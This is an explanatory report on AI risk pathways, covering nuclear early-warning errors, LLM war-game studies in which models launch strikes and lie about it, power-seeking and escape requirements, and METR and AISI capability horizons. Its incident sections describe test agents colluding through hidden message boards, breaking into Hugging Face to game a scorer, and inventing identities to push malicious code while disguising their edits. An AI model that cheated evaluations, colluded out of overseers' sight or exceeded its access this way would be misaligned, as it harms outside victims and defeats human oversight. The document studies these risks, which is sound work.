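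In November 1979 a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer, and the computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later, leaders decided against retaliation because satellites had not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

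The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* connects this alarm with a night-time call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when his military assistant rang to say that other warning systems showed no launches (recounted by WTXL, a Florida television station). In June 1980 the computers produced two more false warnings within four days. After the second, some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

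The best-known Soviet case came in September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

We cannot know whether any of these alarms would have led to war if people had believed them for longer. But in each case the people involved had a second source of evidence and a few minutes to consult it.

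### Giving an order and giving an assessment

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to tell other people whether an attack was real. A government could give that job to an AI and still truthfully say that a human controls the weapons.

For an AI to issue a launch order itself, all four conditions must hold, including launch authority, which no state is known to have given an AI. An AI could also set off a launch by wrongly reporting an attack, which only requires that someone with that authority believe the report. This route is less certain because the person may reject the report, but the AI needs no access to the weapons.

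How well an officer can check a warning of an attack depends on whether the evidence is independent. Suppose that satellites and radar each produce a false warning on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. If one AI interprets the data from both, and its own faults cause the false warnings, both could report the same false attack about once in 1,000 days, or once in less than three years. The officer would see two sources in agreement and have no reason to doubt them. Keeping a human in the chain is a much weaker safeguard if the AI has prepared everything the human sees.

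AI could also help here by spotting that a warning looks like a training exercise or by giving leaders more time. Whether it makes a mistaken launch more or less likely depends on how often it is wrong and whether people keep a separate way to check warnings.

### What nuclear powers have promised

All the nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). China joined the United States in a public statement to this effect in November 2024. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp count that statement as part of "modest progress" in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They also say that nuclear uses of AI are a low priority for the Pentagon, although it is working on AI to protect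 nuclear command systems from cyberattack.

These positions have changed little since. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* from the Russian news site Pravda.Ru. The nuclear-armed states objected that its vague language could restrict military development. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pravda.Ru also reported talks between Russia, China and the United States on an agreement around the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen.

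The promises are about the decision to launch and deal much less with warning and analysis, where AI is already starting to appear, according to the ChinaTalk podcast's *Nukes and AI*.

A government might also see an advantage in giving up human control, because a threat is more convincing when no one can stop it from being carried out. This also makes a mistake more dangerous. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* describes an experiment in which Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz had more than 100 British MPs and 1,000 members of the public read about a Russian nuclear threat over Estonia, to be carried out by either people or an automated system. When the threat was automated,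 the public were over 13% more likely to believe it, and MPs were about 9% more likely to support withdrawing from Estonia's defence.

### Do AI models take the step in simulations?

Researchers have tested what language models do when a simulation gives them a catastrophic option. Jensen and colleagues summarise two such studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China.

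*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) reports 14,400 simulations with 12 models. In 4,800 of them, the model was an agent with full authority to choose from a short list of actions over up to 30 rounds. One of the actions was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. The researchers arranged events so that the agent could not fully complete its task without doing something harmful or dishonest, and they gave each action a 75% chance of a bad outcome. Most models took the catastrophic action, at rates from 13% to 99%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so in the war scenarios. The other simulations tested whether agents lied about the catastrophic action afterwards, and many did.

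The team then told one model, GPT-4o, that it needed a supervisor's permission, which the supervisor never gave. The model still took the catastrophic action, but in no more than ten out of 1,000 runs in any scenario. The rule was only a sentence in its instructions, and the software would still carry out the action.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) is the closest test of a single step. Nine models each advised a fictional nuclear power that had already armed its weapons. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds of the crisis, so each model made only the last decision. In the instructions, Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, that a launch would win immediately and that the enemy could not retaliate, but did not mention civilians.

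When prompted in English, GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 runs, including those its side was about to win. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing and in none otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when its side was winning, but in none when Touchent gave it the same prompt in Japanese. Telling it to reason in English raised that rate from 40% to 93%. Decisions that depend this much on wording are a poor basis for trusting a model with the authority to launch.

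Jensen and colleagues got very different results when they tested eight models on 151 scenarios in which real countries faced a decision. Of these scenarios, 76 were about escalation. Each model answered each version of a question five times, choosing from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others.

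In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played 21 longer games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, and that model was Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times because a random accident in the simulation made its choice more extreme.

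### The trouble with role-play

GPT-5.2 launched every time in Touchent's English test and almost never chose nuclear use in the test by Jensen and colleagues. The difference must come largely from the set-up, and it is unclear whether either result predicts what the model would do with real weapons. A model may treat the scenario as a game and play to win. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so the framing changed their behaviour. Xu and colleagues also gave their agents a task with no harmless way to complete it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses similar methods, acknowledges that agents' behaviour reflects their training, instructions and prompts.

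Xu and colleagues concede that their conclusions may not apply directly to real deployments, but argue that simulations still give useful evidence about how agents behave. Payne replies to a related objection, that his Cold War setting prompted the models to act out history. He says that a recognisable setting lets the models use relevant knowledge, that each model played both sides, and that different models behaved very differently in the same setting.

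Payne's reply shows that the setting did not dictate the results, but it does not show that a model would act the same way if it believed the weapons were real. The rates are therefore poor forecasts, but they are useful as evidence against assuming that a model will always avoid a catastrophic option. A model's tendency to treat crises as games could also be dangerous. In 1979 a computer presented an exercise as a real attack, and an AI adviser might make the opposite mistake by treating a real crisis as an exercise.

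### What the AI is connected to

When a single action sets off a catastrophe, it is usually the last step of a long human project. A state spends decades building an arsenal, or a company spends years putting its software on millions of computers. Once that work is done, the danger from one action by an AI depends mainly on what the AI is connected to and what it is allowed to do without approval, rather than on how far ahead it plans.

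Planning less far ahead might even make some systems readier to act, because a player with no future to protect has less reason to hold back. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time when there was no deadline and in every game that had a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause, and setting a deadline in a game is not the same as training a model to plan less far ahead.

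An AI that is instructed not to launch weapons but is connected to them can still launch in a single step. If it broke the rule in one crisis out of 100, there would be about an even chance of at least one launch over 70 crises, since 1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 51%. Without that connection, the AI would first have to break in, so a launch would require a long intrusion. Disconnection does not prevent the AI from giving people a false assessment, so they also need evidence that has not passed through the same AI.

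| Measure | An AI gives the order | An AI misleads someone who can |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | One, if all four conditions hold | At least two: the false report and the person's decision |
| Skilled working time | Seconds or minutes, after decades of other people's work | Minutes, after the same work |
| Calendar time | About half an hour for an intercontinental missile to arrive | The same, plus a few minutes in which someone may find the error |
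| Who holds the goal between steps | Nobody needs to; a state keeps the weapons ready | Nobody needs to; the person may sincerely be trying to defend the country |

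## Does losing control of AI require an AI that pursues goals persistently?

A loss of control has to last, because the term covers only cases where people have no clear way to regain control. If an AI system escapes its limits, engineers will normally try to switch it off, so something has to keep defeating their attempts. People usually assume that the AI does this itself, because they would otherwise stop it from achieving its goals.

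### Why a capable planner might seek power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out this argument for AI systems with three properties:

- advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion;
- agentic planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world;
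- strategic awareness, meaning that this model represents fairly accurately what the system would gain from having power over people.

A system with only the first property might be an excellent research tool, but one with all three can work out that money, computers and influence would help with almost any objective. It then has a reason to seek power even if nobody gave it that aim. In Carlsmith's comparison, nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, while a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it.

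His argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, on the order of $1 trillion in total.
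5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He calls the estimate highly unstable. The damage in the fourth premise is a thousand times the property-damage threshold in the California and New York laws.

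### What changes if the AI's goals end with the episode

The fifth premise is weakened most if a system has no goals beyond the current episode. A system that gives no weight to anything after the episode has no use for permanent power. It might take over some computers to finish its task, but it would have no reason to guard them afterwards. The first premise can still hold, because a system can have all three properties within a single episode. The sixth can too, because it is a judgement about the outcome, however that comes about.

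The third and fourth premises become weaker but don't fail, because seizing power can pay off before the episode ends. Suppose an AI can spend s hours seizing extra computers that let it work m times as fast. If it has T hours left, this gets more work done only when

m(T − s) > T, or T > ms/(m − 1)

If seizing extra access takes two hours and doubles the AI's speed, it is worthwhile when more than four hours remain, so it would be pointless in a one-hour episode and well worth doing in a three-day one. The risk of getting caught would raise the threshold. But if the AI cannot complete its task without the extra access, seizing it is worthwhile whenever enough time would be left to use it.

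The second premise creates a different difficulty because companies want AI that can run projects for months. They may not build systems whose goals end after a short episode, even if they know how.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) raises a similar worry without starting from power. It considers AI systems with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. It proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing such an objective tends to end in catastrophe once the system is capable enough, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. One example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted, so the danger comes from its competence.

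Random behaviour would be much less safe if nobody reviewed the changes. The proof also doesn't require the AI to pursue its objective for any minimum length of time, although the outcome in the grid example includes a long series of future events.

### What a lasting escape would take

An escaped AI would need computing power and money to pay for it, because leading models run on large numbers of specialised chips. A stolen account would work only until its owner noticed the bill, so the AI would have to keep finding new sources of both.

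The AI would need copies of itself, because people can easily switch off a single one. To make a copy, it has to obtain its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and run them on another machine. If people found and shut down 10% of the copies each day, fewer than half would be left after a week unless the AI kept replacing them.

It would also have to **avoid shutdown** each time people tried something new, such as revoking accounts or cutting the power, and **adapt to opposition** as those people learned from their failures. A program that follows a fixed plan can sometimes survive. The Conficker worm, which spread in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers years later. But a leading AI model is too large to sit unnoticed on an old office computer the way a worm can.

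A takeover would also require the AI to gain influence over companies, governments or armies and hold it against organised resistance. The main exception would be a catastrophe so destructive that it left nobody able to resist.

The UK AI Security Institute has used RepliBench, a set of 20 simplified tasks, to measure some of the skills an AI would need to escape. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

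The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying a model onto new machines and keeping access to them, which are among the skills a lasting escape depends on most. AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in order without being noticed. Even if each of four stages worked 60% of the time, all four would succeed only about 13% of the time if none could be retried.

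AISI found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being asked. Its results cover only models released by October 2025 and probably understate what today's models can do, but greater skill would not show that a model was inclined to use it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

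In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which should have been isolated from one another. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in a shared internal service, and other agents found them. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

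The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the proof for any task without doing the task, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues judged that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions. Greenblatt (2026) lists both among the reasons the agents gave, with learning about the scorer the most common. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, so the agents could have passed with the proof they already had.

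Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this behaviour. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. Many of them thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose, but agents also generally tended to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work together in other settings, which may explain this. The group's aim still concerned the test, but it extended beyond any one agent's run.

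### How the work outlasted individual runs

SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that agents left when they used up their computing budgets, submitted an answer or otherwise failed. Newcomers read the messages and took up the work. About ten hours after the first message, the agent that had started the message board passed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. That agent then coordinated hundreds of others. Technical resets sometimes wiped an agent's recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board.

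Habits may also have carried over through training. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and on 5 July the company closed their message board by taking the compromised service offline. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July with new agents, which had found another way to communicate a day later. OpenAI says it had trained these agents while the earlier board existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication. The new agents therefore probably had a learned tendency to look for another board.

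A series of short runs could sustain a project for much longer than any one run lasts. If each run lasts an hour and the next one continues the project with a probability of 0.9, the project lasts an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 runs, or ten hours. If three new agents read the notes each hour, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of continuing the project, at least one does so with a probability of 0.999. The project then lasts an average of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

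The runs in July were much longer than that. Many of the agents' records contained millions of tokens, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. Shorter runs might therefore have prevented some of the trouble, even though work could pass from one run to another.

The agents also depended on a few coordinators. Early on 12 July, a large group of runs ended at once, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though the loss of the coordinators may not be the only reason, because the agents had also found little that helped them trick the scorer. The investigators had to rely heavily on other AI agents to read the records, and those made mistakes, so who coordinated whom is less certain than the overall scale.

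### Unsanctioned actions in an AISI test

Later that month AISI found similar behaviour in one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

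Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent adapted to opposition, as an escaped AI would have to, but it did so to solve the challenge AISI had set.

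One agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and left accounts and files for them to use. Later agents found and used these, so here too the work passed from one run to another.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible, but agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world. It couldn't tell how far the agents understood that they were contacting real people.

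### How far the two incidents resemble a loss of control

Agents in both incidents took serious unauthorised action to pass a test. This counts against the idea that an AI becomes dangerous only when it has long-term goals. It also means that developers cannot assume an agent with a narrow, short task will stay within its limits.

Neither incident was a lasting loss of control. AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour of the security alert. OpenAI took much longer to notice what was happening. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but decided they didn't need to stop it, and the company didn't recognise the connection with Hugging Face until 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the family of models mainly responsible, but it found one more version running on 29 July.

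For most of that time, nobody was trying to stop the agents, so the incidents are little evidence of whether they could have resisted a determined shutdown. The conditions were also unusual. In a later test, OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. That is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that the same models would behave very differently in ordinary use.

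### Losing control without a scheming AI

People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. In a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, people lose much of their influence, even if every AI system does the job it was given.

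Competition drives the process. A bank that lets AI decide on loans may undercut one that pays people to do it, so the second bank switches to AI too. Ten years later, neither has enough experienced staff to go back to having people make the decisions. Similar changes elsewhere can reinforce this. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters.

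In this scenario, people give up power piece by piece, usually for sensible reasons, whereas in Carlsmith's scenario AI systems take it from them. The persistent goals are those of companies and governments, which pursue profit, growth or security year after year. Each AI system could have no goal beyond its current task, such as assessing a loan application.

The main objection is that such a slow process gives people time to correct it. They can pass laws, vote out governments, or require companies to keep trained staff who can take over from the AI. Societies have sometimes acted in time against gradual dangers, as when governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. An AI that resisted correction would be much harder to deal with than a bank's lending policy.

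Kulveit and colleagues answer that the process weakens the means of correction as it goes on. Voters may still hold elections, but if officials depend on AI to draft policies and explain their effects, it becomes harder to know what to change or how to change it. People therefore have to insist on correction while they still have the skills and influence to do so, and it may not be obvious when they lose them. So far there is little direct evidence on either side, because people still make most important decisions in companies and governments.

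| Measure | Takeover or lasting escape | Hugging Face incident | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Many, with more each time people respond | Many, spread over hundreds of runs | Many decisions to delegate, which nobody planned as a sequence |
| Skilled working time | Unknown | Unknown, but many runs used millions of tokens | None needs to go towards causing the loss of control |
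| Calendar time | Indefinite, because control must stay lost | About five days from the first message to the last serious attack | Probably years or decades |
| Who holds the goal between steps | The AI, perhaps across many copies | The agents, through shared messages that outlasted individual runs | Nobody holds a goal of taking control; companies and governments pursue their ordinary aims |

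## What do measured AI task lengths say about which paths are within reach?

Of the four measures of length, skilled working time is the one that researchers regularly measure for AI systems. They report it as a time horizon, in minutes or hours. Comparing that figure with the hours a pathway needs is informative for some pathways, but it can lead us to overestimate or underestimate what an AI could do alone.

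### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure of AI task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR calculates it from how long people take to complete each task and how often an AI succeeds.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeeded. For the others, it relies on expert estimates or on times from its own checks of the task. An AI then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

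P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

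A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people that METR times are also new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a job. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

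### The latest figures

METR released its Time Horizon 1.1 task suite in January 2026 and used it for most of the year. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on this suite, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few long tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours.

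On 20 November 2026, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. Faisal says this task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's 2025 paper found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024.

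The growth rate of the task lengths AI can handle is more certain than the lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the people METR timed differed a lot in speed. If they were all unusually fast or slow by that much, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 16 hours could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

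The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily for longer ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons probably came from crossing the easier range between two and 30 minutes.

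### AISI's cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks task lengths separately for cybersecurity, which is closer to an actual pathway. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate how long the rest would take. It reports the 80% horizon. To compare older and newer models, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows in its simulated company networks.

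Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI's analysis of METR's software results gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

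Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend implied. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, a 4.7-month doubling time would give about 45 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours, on every attempt, within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the last one once AISI removed the limit. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can no longer be used to find where these models start to fail. It is too early to say whether the two models began a faster trend or were a one-time jump.

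AISI's result for Mythos Preview is hard to reconcile with an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks. The two organisations may have tested different versions, and six tasks is a small sample. But the model may be better at hacking than at the mix of work METR tests, in which case a general horizon would understate what it can do in an attack.

### From even odds to near certainty

Neither organisation measures reliability at 99%. METR explains that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to calculate it instead. He assumed that an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of finishing then halves with every additional h hours, as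 the amount of a radioactive substance does with every half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a version of the same essay, gives one reason to expect this. If a task has many steps and failing any one of them ends the attempt, a longer task has proportionally more chances to fail.

An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete a 40-hour task with probability 2^(−40/16), or about 18%. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person no more than 16 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes.

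The formula predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be 32% of its 50% horizon, which can be checked for models where METR has published both. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes on METR's original suite, a figure discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. For GPT-5, the formula predicts 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25. Both models were less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies.

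Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that the failure rate falls with task length for every model he examined. Hamilton's version adds one number, k:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

When k is 1, this is the original formula. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows the results for all three values, given a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

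| Time a person needs for the task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 30% | 38% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon falls to 21 minutes for GPT-5, close to METR's 25. For Opus 4.5 it falls to 44 minutes, still well above METR's 27. Ord says he is puzzled by Opus 4.5 and that the data for any single model are noisy.

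The falling failure rate may reflect differences between tasks rather than an AI becoming more reliable as it works. GPT-5 always failed at some tasks and always succeeded at others of similar length. Such a mix also produces a falling rate, because a model will often fail even at a short task if it lacks a necessary skill, but may do well even at a long one if it has every skill the task needs.

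This matters most for pathways where one mistake ends the attempt. A misaligned AI that tries to escape and gets caught may never have another chance, and a spy who alerts the target may lose years of preparation. Both need something much closer to 99% than to 50%. On Hamilton's formula, the 99% horizon for the model in the table is about 50 seconds instead of 14 minutes. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Nobody therefore knows how long a task these systems could complete almost without fail, though the answer is probably far below the headline figure. (A failed test is also different from a fatal mistake, since the AI may only have run out of ideas without doing anything a defender would notice.)

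An attacker with many possible victims has no such need. A criminal group that attacks 100 companies with an 18% chance at each can expect 18 successes. The lower half of the table matters more for such an attacker, and there the assumption of a constant failure rate understated the chance of success. For a month-long task, that assumption gave a chance of one in 1,000, but the chance is about one in 16 if k is 0.6.

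### Pathways against horizons

The next table compares working times from the earlier pathways with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly that of the best models of November 2026. Each working year equals 2,000 hours.

| Pathway, or part of one | Skilled working time | Compared with 40 hours | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful command from an AI that already has authority | Seconds or minutes | Far below | Safety systems and human checks |
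| Advice on one hard step of a laboratory project | Minutes to hours | Below | Whether the person can carry out the advice |
| Taking over The Last Ones, a simulated company network | About 20 hours | Below | Getting in, and avoiding defenders |
| The industrial part of the 2022 attack in Ukraine | About 350 hours for each person, if they worked full time for two months | About nine times as long | The size of the team, and its years of practice |
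| One version of Stuxnet | 5,000 to 10,000 hours | 125 to 250 times as long | Tests on real centrifuges |
| A whole biological weapons programme | Many person-years even for a small group | Far above | Most of the work is physical |
| A lasting escape from human control | Unknown, with no end point | No comparison possible | People's attempts to regain control |

If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach the working time for that version of Stuxnet in seven or eight doublings, a little over two years from November 2026. METR's doubling times describe the past, and even a correct extrapolation would apply only to tasks like those METR tests, so this date shouldn't be read as a forecast of when an AI could build another Stuxnet.

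### Why the match is loose

METR's time horizon measures working time, not calendar time. An AI that could do all the skilled work in a 122-day espionage intrusion might still spend most of those days waiting. METR's tasks involve almost no waiting, so the horizon doesn't show whether the AI would keep to its goal during those days.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, not laboratory work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has published a horizon for laboratory work. In the Hong trial, help from models that could already do more than an hour of software work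 did not measurably raise the share of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks.

**Tests have clean scoring and no opponent.** Each of METR's original tasks had a clear goal that a computer could check. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR found that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models came close, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. An attack is messier still when a defender changes passwords and closes routes while the attacker works.

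**Attackers can retry or split the work.** METR scores an AI on single attempts without help. Suppose a person divides a 40-hour task into ten four-hour pieces, checks each result, and reruns a failed piece once. If the AI has a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task and fails at a constant rate, this raises its chance of finishing the 40-hour task from 18% to 77%. The gain is smaller if the AI can't do some of the pieces at all. GPT-5 succeeded in about half of its attempts at tasks of about two hours, but it failed every attempt at a third of those tasks, so unlimited retries would have raised its success rate to at most about two-thirds.

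Some long projects also divide into parts that don't depend on each other. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an AI with a short horizon could do them all. Searching a thousand programs for flaws is one example. An attacker who can divide a project this way can use a much less capable AI than the total hours suggest, but one who faces an alert defender needs a more capable AI.

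### The dispute over what horizons are good for

AISI calls horizons inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly and has no trouble with others that people find hard. It still publishes them because they give governments a measure of autonomy that can be tracked over time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a stronger endorsement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which calls METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

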